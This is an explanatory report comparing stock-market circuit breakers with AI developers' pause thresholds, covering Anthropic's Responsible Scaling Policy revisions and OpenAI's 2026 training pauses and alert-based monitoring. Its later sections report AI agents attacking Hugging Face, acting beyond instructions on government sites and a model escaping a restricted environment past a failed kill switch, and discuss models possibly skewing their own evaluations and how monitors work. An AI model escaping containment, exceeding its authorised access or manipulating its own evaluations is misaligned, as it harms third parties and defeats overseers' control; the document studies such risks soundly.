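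1/S = w/S_A + (1 − w)/S_B,

where S_A is the price if everyone were as optimistic as the first investor, S_B is the price if everyone were as pessimistic as the second, and w is the optimist's share of all wealth. Once the market closes, the optimist can no longer sell if the news gets worse and might be unable to repay a loan. The optimist therefore stops borrowing, and the price has to fall far enough for the pessimist to put all their wealth into the stock. At that point the price is S_B, however little the pessimist owns.

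For example, if S_A is 100, S_B is 98.5 and the optimist has 90% of the wealth, the price is 99.85 while the market is open and 98.5 when it closes. The price has to fall by this difference as it approaches the threshold, so each piece of bad news moves it further than usual. The optimist also sells early to reduce the debt, so the threat of a halt affects prices before the halt happens.

Chen and colleagues calculate the effect for a 5% threshold and a stock whose underlying value has a volatility (standard deviation) of 3% a day. Without a circuit breaker, the volatility of the price peaks at about 3.2%. With one, it reaches 6% at the threshold if the price gets there a quarter of the way through the day, and 4.5% if three-quarters of the way through.

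A rough calculation shows what higher volatility does to the chance of a halt. If the price moves randomly with a constant daily volatility σ, the chance that it falls another d percentage points within a fraction h of the day is about

2Φ(−d / (σ√h)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With two points to go and half the day left, the chance is 35% at a volatility of 3% and 53% at 4.5%. In the model, volatility rises mainly near the threshold, so the true increase would be smaller.

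Traders' reactions make it hard to choose a threshold from old data. Chen and colleagues warn that records from a period without a circuit breaker can severely understate how often one would halt trading. AP's *World could face months of Chinese market aftershocks* (2016) cites an estimate that China's rule would have stopped trading 20 times in the last quarter of 2015. Even this high count is based on past prices, so it does not allow for traders who would have sold earlier if the rule had existed.

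The metric also affects whether a circuit breaker appears to work. In the model, a tighter threshold makes very large gaps between a day's highest and lowest prices less common, partly because trading stops before the price can fall further. But it can raise typical volatility during the day. A regulator that looked only at the daily gap would probably think the rule had calmed the market.

### The US rule and March 2020

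The United States had two trading halts in one day long before China did. On 27 October 1997, a 350-point (4.54%) fall in the Dow triggered a 30-minute halt. Prices dropped quickly after trading resumed, and 24 minutes later the fall reached 550 points, about 7%, which closed the market early. The exchanges later widened the thresholds and changed which index they used.

US circuit breakers currently trigger when the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% from the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% halts trading for 15 minutes, but only before 15:25 and at most once a day for each threshold. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. The rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which US exchanges wrote with advice from large trading firms, gives the details.

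| Date | Time of 7% fall | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 09:34:13 | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 09:35:44 | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 09:30:01 | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | 5.2% |

The index never fell by 13%. The MWCB Working Group found that volatility fell soon after each reopening to about its level on other days in that turbulent period, and concluded that the halts had probably calmed the market. However, prices might have settled without a halt, and the exchanges were judging their own rule.

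### Evidence for and against a magnet effect

Studies of March 2020 disagree about what traders did before the halts. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade association, found that traders tended to be less aggressive just before a halt, the opposite of a magnet effect. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, by Dong, Chen and colleagues, examined nine halts in six countries that month. It found that price moves accelerated as markets approached their limits, but trading volume fell in most cases. Buyers may have withdrawn, which can make prices drop quickly without a rush to sell.

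The published version of *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), supports the magnet effect with data on S&P 500 futures, contracts whose price follows the index. According to Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, the researchers measured how far the market was from the next threshold at each moment between 2013 and 2020. As the distance shrank, volatility and trading volume rose, and sharp falls became more likely relative to sharp rises. This method has the advantage of not depending on just a few halts. But a market close to the threshold has also just fallen a long way, which can raise volatility even if traders aren't reacting to the threshold.

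The March 2020 halts are a poor test of whether traders sell early for fear of a halt. Three of them came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, and on 16 March traders had one second to react before the halt. The index fell towards the threshold more slowly only on 18 March, over a couple of hours. By then, traders had seen the market reopen after three halts in nine days, so they had less reason to fear being unable to sell.

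Evidence from China is mixed too. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the halts delayed the adjustment of prices to new information and added volatility. But *The Applicability of Chinese Circuit Breaker*, which used 2015 data on the daily price limits for individual Chinese stocks, found no magnet effect overall, although a falling index made one more likely. It recommended that regulators try a circuit breaker for falls.

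A magnet effect therefore seems likely when a threshold is close and crossing it locks investors in for hours. The evidence is much weaker for a distant threshold with a short halt. Circuit breakers rarely stop trading (the US rule did so only once between 1988 and 2020), so more data will be slow to arrive. The UK government's *Stock market circuit breakers* also notes this difficulty.

### Spacing, length of halt and reopening

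China's thresholds were two points apart, and the higher one closed the market for the day. In the US, a market that reopens after a 7% fall must drop six more points to trigger the next halt, which lasts only 15 minutes, and 13 more to close for the day. By the formula above, with half the day left and a volatility of 3%, the chance of falling another two points is 35%, compared with about 0.5% for another six. Chinese traders therefore had good reason to expect a closure even before anyone sold early.

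The right spacing depends on how much prices normally move. Vereckey reports that Hui Chen, who co-wrote *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, thinks China should have set wider thresholds than the US because its market is more volatile. A tight threshold puts the market close to a halt more often, and the paper's model predicts the most extra volatility when a halt is close.

A longer halt gives people more time to think but also makes being locked in worse. The US and China dealt with the end of the day in opposite ways. From 15:25 onwards, US exchanges do not halt trading for a 7% or 13% fall, because a 15-minute halt that late could last until the close. China's rule closed the market after a 5% move in the last 15 minutes, which gave traders a reason to sell before any halt.

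Reopening the market requires a way to find prices that buyers and sellers will accept. US exchanges collect orders during the halt, then hold an auction in each stock that matches buyers and sellers at a single price. In all four March 2020 halts, every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the halt's end. However, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose just after reopening. It also found that the halts encouraged people to buy the stocks that had fallen most.

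Related markets have to coordinate when they stop and restart, or traders can move from one to another. In March 2020, staff at CME, the Chicago exchange for S&P 500 futures, manually halted futures trading about a minute after each stock market halt. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in those gaps. Since October 2020, CME has reopened futures five minutes before stocks, so that stock traders can see a current price before they trade again.

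### Should the threshold be public?

Stock market thresholds would be hard to keep secret, though the main argument for secrecy is that traders cannot rush to sell ahead of a threshold they don't know. US exchanges have to halt more than 9,000 securities at nearly the same moment, so a shared data system sends them the day's three trigger values each morning. Anyone who learned a secret value could profit by selling before everyone else, and the first halt would reveal it anyway. Until then, nervous investors might sell earlier because they would not know how much further prices could fall.

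A regulator could instead keep some discretion. Chen argues that price alone is a poor basis for a halt and that regulators should look for direct signs of disorderly trading. He saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" before the March 2020 halts and suspects they were unnecessary. Discretion might prevent a halt when traders are responding sensibly to terrible news. However, traders would then try to guess what the regulator was about to do, and the regulator might hesitate when a fixed rule would have acted.

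A stock market is probably better off with a public threshold well beyond ordinary price moves and a short halt when prices reach it. Investors can then plan for the threshold, and they usually have little reason to act on it.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

An AI system's operators and users may also anticipate a shutoff. In the earlier example, the lender stops its credit model when the default rate passes 5%. If stricter human loan officers then take over, brokers who see the rate approaching 5% might rush in their weakest applications while the model is still approving them. When those loans go bad, the default rate rises further, as in the magnet effect.

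The lender's own staff have the opposite incentive if a shutoff would cost them money. As the rate approaches 5%, they might give struggling borrowers more time to pay, keeping the rate below the threshold without making any loan safer. Developers may likewise change what they build to stay under a limit. Whether a metric is drawn to a known threshold or held just below it depends on who can influence the metric and what they would lose in a shutoff.

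The comparison fails in other respects. A stock index combines the decisions of many traders, so the exchange has no single monitored system to repair or retire. It lets the same people trade again after 15 minutes, whereas a faulty model that restarts after a fixed wait will still be faulty. The index also accurately measures the prices people have just paid. The 7% fall on 12 March 2020 was real, and the dispute is over whether halting trading helped. The readings for the readmission model and the credit model, by contrast, may be wrong even if nobody knows where the threshold is.

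## Anthropic's commitment to pause at capability thresholds, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy. For more than two years the RSP included a commitment to pause training or release if a model reached a capability threshold before adequate safeguards were ready. Anthropic chose the thresholds, runs many of the tests itself and can rewrite the policy, whereas stock exchanges halt trading based on prices that thousands of traders set. In February 2026 Anthropic limited the commitment to certain situations involving its competitors. Nine months later it told investors that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

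### How the if-then commitment worked

Anthropic (2026), in a post explaining the February change, describes the original policy as a set of if-then commitments. If a model had a certain dangerous ability, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards. For example, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would need better protection against theft and filters to block dangerous requests. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely blank until it better understood what more capable models would require.

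GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research organisation, explains that the 2023 version of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the RSP as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

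Anthropic's commitment to pause had a better restart condition than the lender's rule in the opening section, because Anthropic could resume only once it had the missing safeguards.

| Version | In force from | Main change to the thresholds or the pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Pause if safeguards fall behind |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Drops fixed tests in favour of an overall case for safety; adds a threshold for AI research |
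| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold in two; adds one for help to state weapons programmes |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrows the list of attackers that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Makes the pause depend on competitors |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Redefines the AI research threshold; confirms that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefines the threshold for novel biological weapons |
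| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Raises the bar for the AI research threshold |

Several early revisions loosened the rule. The 2023 policy had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Version 2.0 turned it into a checkpoint that prompts more testing, because Anthropic had concluded that such abilities did not yet call for ASL-3. Version 2.2 removed company insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, the same month Anthropic first put ASL-3 into effect. Anthropic reasoned that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk. Both decisions may have been right, but Anthropic was loosening its own rule as its models got closer to the thresholds.

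### What replaced the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the version now in force, lists two sets of safeguards for each threshold. Anthropic plans to carry out the first set whatever other companies do. The second set is what Anthropic thinks the whole industry would need to keep the risk of catastrophe low, but it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

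The policy still commits Anthropic to delay development and deployment in two situations:

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and it will delay until it does or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It must then reduce risk at least as much as they do, and will delay until it can.

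If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

The policy defines a "highly capable" model as one that crosses the AI research threshold, so a dangerous result on biological weapons alone no longer triggers a promised delay. The policy also does not require a delay when a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is the case that worries Anthropic most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but it would decide at the time.

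The change also moved the burden of proof. Under version 2.0, Anthropic had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold, so uncertainty favoured safeguards. Anthropic now has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, which favours continuing when it is unsure. It expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

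Anthropic has replaced the old structure with risk reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether each report makes a good enough case for going ahead. If that case relies heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

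### Tests, effort and safety margins

The 2023 policy relied on tests specified in advance, such as tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Version 2.0 dropped them because fixed tests can miss new dangers or set off an alarm too early. A positive case can draw on more kinds of evidence, but depends more on the experts who assemble it.

A test shows what a model can do only if the testers try hard enough to bring out its full ability. If a model solves a dangerous task in 20% of attempts, and the testers count the best of ten independent attempts, it succeeds 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, of the time. Whether it crosses a 50% threshold therefore depends on how many attempts the testers allow. Anthropic (2026), in its log of policy updates, acknowledges that some of its tests in the policy's first year left out basic techniques, including counting the best of several attempts and asking the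 model to reason step by step. It judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low.

The 2023 policy also called for a sixfold safety margin in effective compute, a measure of training that counts computing power and better algorithms. In principle, a test should raise an alarm at one-sixth of the effective compute at which the dangerous ability would appear. If the developer repeats the test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a model that was just short of the alarm at one test will still be below the threshold by a factor of 1.5 at the next. But Anthropic found it could not predict abilities well enough to establish such a margin. In one area it had used observation and rough estimates instead, and version 2.0 of the policy dropped the fixed figure.

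Google DeepMind, which Anthropic credits with adopting a broadly similar framework within months of the first RSP, uses two thresholds to create a safety margin. Its Frontier Safety Framework (2024) defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without more safeguards. Early-warning evaluations have a lower alert threshold, which gives the company time to respond before a model reaches the critical level. In 2025, for example, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level. A separate alert threshold lets a developer act on an unclear result without first declaring the model dangerous. However, choosing the gap between the thresholds requires the kind of prediction that Anthropic found it could not make.

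### The biological threshold

One RSP threshold covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. By early 2026, Claude models passed most of the tests that Anthropic could run quickly, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Passing them didn't prove that the risk was high, because a model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help a beginner succeed in a laboratory.

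Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that by the time they finish, more powerful models are available. This form of detection delay gets worse as development speeds up.

Anthropic says that preset capability levels proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. It could see models approaching a threshold but could not say whether they had crossed it, a situation it calls a "zone of ambiguity". In such cases it put the safeguards in place anyway, as it did with ASL-3 in May 2025. It had also hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but "we can't rule it out" was a weak argument for action.

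The wording of a threshold can also change before anyone determines whether a model has crossed it. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), the threshold for novel weapons covered models that could significantly help expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The current wording lowers the required damage to a level comparable to COVID-19 or worse, but the model must now be able to replace one of the few hundred specialists such a team would otherwise need to recruit. A model could therefore cross either threshold without crossing the other.

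### The AI research threshold

The second example concerns AI that can do AI research, which could make every other danger arrive sooner. Version 2.1 had two thresholds for this. The lower one, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, which was close to what the policy required for models that crossed the threshold.

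Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold. Under the current wording, Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress dramatically accelerates. The second condition requires progress at double the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

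Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in two, so a doubled rate is 81-fold growth in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

Version 3.1 compared the actual rate of progress only with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 also compares it with the fastest rate Anthropic observed over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Suppose effective compute used to grow ninefold a year and would now grow only threefold without AI, but AI keeps it at ninefold. One year then brings the growth that would otherwise take two, since 3 × 3 = 9. This meets the doubling threshold in version 3.1 but not the one in version 3.4. Anthropic argues that such a trend may continue without speeding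 up, whereas the threshold should detect the start of runaway self-improvement. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's report of that name, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of AI research had saturated, meaning models scored too close to the maximum for the scores to be informative. Anthropic then had to rely more on trends and judgement.

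METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed that judgement twice. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February report, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. The August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. Even so, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold.

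METR also made its own estimate, using about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviews with staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. The threshold is 2 times, so the range extends from clearly below it to clearly above it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the same findings that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold.

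On 9 November, Anthropic published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not itself meet the threshold. The next day, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to count an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

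Counting expected progress reduces detection delay. Test scores show an acceleration only after the research that caused it is over, and Zinner notes that Anthropic had already admitted to recognising one such acceleration in hindsight. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than measurements. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic said that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

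### Models that work on their own evaluations

Anthropic's models also help produce the readings. In the system card published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic reported using the model to debug the infrastructure used to evaluate it. Anthropic warned that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could use such work to influence the measurement of its own abilities. It described this as a possible risk and did not report observing it.

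This work could distort a reading without any bad intent. If a model fails a test because of a fault in the testing software, repairing the fault makes the reading more accurate. But if engineers and the model look for faults mainly after surprising results, they will correct errors in one direction more often than in the other. A careless repair could also make a task easier or harder than its designers planned, and reviewers who are short of time may not notice.

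Such involvement has probably grown. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) cites the August risk report for the claim that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that goes into Anthropic's production software. That figure covers far more than evaluation code, so it doesn't show how much of the testing depends on Claude. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) include Claude's own review of the risk assessment. They also list as limitations that models may have stronger hidden abilities, and may recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

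Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems used inside AI companies could manipulate both the training of their successors and the evidence about their own safety. In its recommendations for the industry, it calls for very high standards of evidence and a careful check for manipulation once models do much of the research behind a risk assessment. Anthropic itself plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. If the searching model shares a flaw with the model it monitors, it may miss behaviour caused by that flaw, so people or an unrelated system need to do some of the checks.

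Estimates of speed-up have a different weakness. The August report said that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. As with the lender's model, the baseline is missing. Engineers who use Claude every day have no record of how long the same work would have taken without it, and their habits and choice of projects have also changed. The estimate is therefore uncertain even if everyone is honest and no model interferes.

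### Was Anthropic right to drop the pause?

Anthropic gives three reasons for the change: ambiguous thresholds, a political climate hostile to regulation, and higher-level safeguards that one company would struggle to provide alone. For the third, it cites a report in which the research organisation RAND found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic says it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to make compliance easy, but this would have defeated their purpose.

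Anthropic's main argument for giving up the commitment is that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence the field. This argument is strongest for a long pause in a close race. It is weaker if the pause is short or if other companies would follow Anthropic's lead, as several did when it published its first policy. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the commitment because of a forecast.

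GovAI considers it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep a written commitment it won't honour. But it warns that other developers may use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

Critics call the change a broken promise. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. If it can withdraw the promise as that disadvantage approaches, outsiders have less reason to trust the conditional version that replaced it. GovAI's point about honesty does not fully answer this criticism, because even an honest withdrawal leaves nobody bound by the promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticises Anthropic's broader strategy. Anthropic hopes to lead a "race to the top" in which competitors copy its safety practices,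 but he thinks those practices are still "woefully inadequate" and that the strategy also draws others into a race towards superintelligence.

A commitment to pause can fail because a developer cannot tell whether it has crossed a threshold, or because it knows or strongly suspects that it has but would lose too much by stopping. Anthropic's account includes both problems, but its two examples suggest that incentives mattered more. The evidence on biological risk was ambiguous, and Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards anyway because it could do so at what it calls reasonable cost. The evidence on AI research was also ambiguous, but the required safeguards might have been impossible for one company to provide alone, and Anthropic changed the rule. Two decisions by one company are limited evidence, but better tests would not have made the safeguards easier to provide.

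In November 2026, Anthropic decided that it had met the threshold, so measurement was no longer an obstacle. Under the current policy, however, meeting the threshold requires a delay only if Anthropic also has a clear lead or its competitors can all show that their own risks are contained. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", but he does want to slow it down and describes several steps the company has taken voluntarily.

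Anthropic's largest pause is a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next generation of models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that no safety incident caused the delay, and that Anthropic will use the time to improve the next model's security and alignment. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on improving future ones.

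Amodei describes six weeks as very substantial in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news, which suggests investors were not worried. The announcement also came amid growing criticism from AI safety researchers and campaigners, so a short pause may have hurt the company less than its argument about acting alone implies. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

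## OpenAI's training pause of August 2026

Six months after Anthropic limited its commitment to pause, OpenAI paused part of its training. AI agents at OpenAI had broken out of their intended environment, and tests suggested that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached a capability threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's written policy called for some of the company's response. People at the company decided most of the rest case by case, but they also introduced an alert rule that works much like a shutoff rule.

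### What OpenAI paused

In July 2026, news broke that OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the response. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the remaining work item by item to decide what could safely resume.

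Astra had no part in the Hugging Face incident. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI separately concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the higher of the two levels of cyber capability in its policy. OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

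The post of 18 August describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results on tasks. The pause covered the latest models OpenAI meant to release, and the company used the time to secure its research environments and extend its monitoring. The post gives no start date, but Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, dates the company's first halt to July, so at least part of the slowdown probably came before the Astra finding.

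When OpenAI published the post, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Many Astra workloads were also paused until staff could move them to more secure environments, starting with safety and alignment research.

### What the policy required

OpenAI first published its policy on dangerous capabilities in December 2023. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), commits OpenAI to having sufficient safeguards before it releases a model with High capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. For a model with Critical capability, it also needs safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

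OpenAI had concluded only that Astra might be Critical. The framework calls for a halt when a model reaches the Critical level, and for extra safeguards when OpenAI forecasts that it will. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown on Astra as a requirement of the framework. That seems right for the extra safeguards, and pausing Astra work that lacked them was a direct way to comply.

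The two-week pause and the hold on the largest run are harder to trace to the framework. OpenAI attributed them to the Hugging Face incident and the Astra finding, and wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework. It also introduced monitoring for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model it had rated High, and began requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

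The halt has a weak restart condition. It lasts until OpenAI has specified what a Critical standard would be, and OpenAI writes that standard itself. Safeguards must still separately meet the requirement to sufficiently minimise the risk during development, but OpenAI also judges whether they do.

| Decision | Basis | Automatic or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Treat Astra as possibly Critical | Tests and expert assessments | Judgement |
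| Pause Astra work without the new controls | A list of required controls | A rule, once OpenAI had chosen the controls |
| Pause reinforcement learning for two weeks | Time needed to improve security and monitoring | Judgement |
| Hold the largest run | Evidence from smaller runs | Judgement |
| Alert staff to a likely serious violation | Output of the monitoring system | Automatic |
| Pause the activity that caused the alert | No proof within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | A default that staff carry out |

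OpenAI's automated evaluations have "indicative thresholds", scores fixed in advance that suggest a model may have reached a capability level, but even reaching one does not trigger anything automatically. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. A committee of the board oversees these decisions. In a September post quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI stressed that people still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems".

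Relying on judgement lets a company act on events that no fixed score would have covered, such as the Hugging Face incident, which involved agents' behaviour more than any one model's test results. But the decision to restart then also depends on judgement. OpenAI planned to use smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather evidence of alignment before starting the largest one, but small runs may not reveal what a larger one will produce. *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the company.

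The framework's threshold for AI self-improvement shows how late a measured threshold can trigger. One way to reach Critical is for AI to spend several months producing each new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks. After three months at that pace, OpenAI would already have about three new generations. The framework therefore also has a leading indicator, a research agent that outperforms human scientists, which doesn't require waiting for the acceleration.

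### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's new monitoring starts with small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the short piece of text it produces at each step. If something looks suspicious, the detectors pass the case to other AI systems, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. If those systems find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams are paged. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

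Suppose the system sends 1,000 such alerts, of which 50 are real. Within 30 minutes, staff confirm 20 of the real violations and clear 700 of the 950 false alarms. They remain unsure about the other 280 alerts, 30 real and 250 false. The table compares three possible rules.

| Rule | Real violations stopped | False alarms that interrupt work |
|---|---|---|
| Pause only after confirming a violation | 20 of 50 | 0 |
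| Pause unless staff show that the alarm is false | 50 of 50 | 250 |
| Pause at once, then investigate | 50 of 50, up to half an hour sooner | 950, most of them for half an hour or less |

OpenAI chose the middle rule, under which anyone who wants a flagged run to continue must show that it is safe. If there is doubt, OpenAI pauses the run. Anthropic's current policy instead requires whoever wants a pause to justify it.

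Whether the burden belongs there depends on what each mistake costs. If an unclear alert has a probability p of being real, pausing is worthwhile when

p > C / (C + H),

where C is the cost of a needless pause and H is the harm from letting a real violation continue. In the example, p is 30/280, or about 11%, so pausing pays if the harm is more than about eight times the cost. If the harm is 100 times the cost, staff should pause even when the chance of a real violation is only 1%. For an agent that might be breaking into another company's computers, H is probably large enough. The case for pausing at once is also strong if alerts are rare and work can easily resume.

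In addition to the time the rule allows for investigation, OpenAI has a target of 30 minutes for issuing an alert after its monitoring system detects concerning activity. If the alert and the investigation both take the full time, the activity continues for an hour. An agent that acts every five seconds would take 720 actions in that hour, in addition to any it took before the monitoring system detected the activity.

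Since staff carry out the pause, the rule also depends on how they behave under pressure. A team tired by dozens of false alarms, or researchers whose experiment is at stake, may accept weaker evidence as conclusive. The post leaves open who decides if the teams disagree and when a paused activity may restart. More importantly, the burden of proof shifts only after an alert, so nobody has to justify continuing if the monitors miss a violation.

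### What the monitoring costs

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, although the figure varies a great deal between workloads. The percentage applies only to this monitored inference, not to OpenAI's total computing. If monitored inference made up 40% of the total, for example, the overhead would equal 8% of the total.

Working in stages reduces the computing needed for monitoring. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the small detectors use 5% as much computing as the sessions they monitor, and that investigating a session uses one and a half times as much as the session itself. If the detectors flag 10% of sessions for investigation, monitoring requires 5% + 0.1 × 150%, or 20%, as much computing as the sessions. A more sensitive setting that flags 20% of sessions would require 35%. A lower threshold therefore uses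 more computing power as well as more staff time, which gives a company in a race a reason to set it high.

OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. Since 7 August it has also required monitoring whenever anyone runs Astra with tools. Before the change, the company had concentrated monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and left some training and other tool use unmonitored, so a violation there could not have raised an alarm.

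### A second pause and two later models

OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). That was less than four weeks after the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. Under the framework, OpenAI could release the model if it either concluded that the model was below Critical or showed that its safeguards were sufficient.

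OpenAI paused training again in late September, which Condon counts as the second pause in three months. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that OpenAI linked the pause to an incident on 20 September, in which a research model got out of a restricted training environment and a kill switch failed. The incident was separate from one OpenAI had disclosed just before the pause, in which its agents acted beyond their instructions on US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again.

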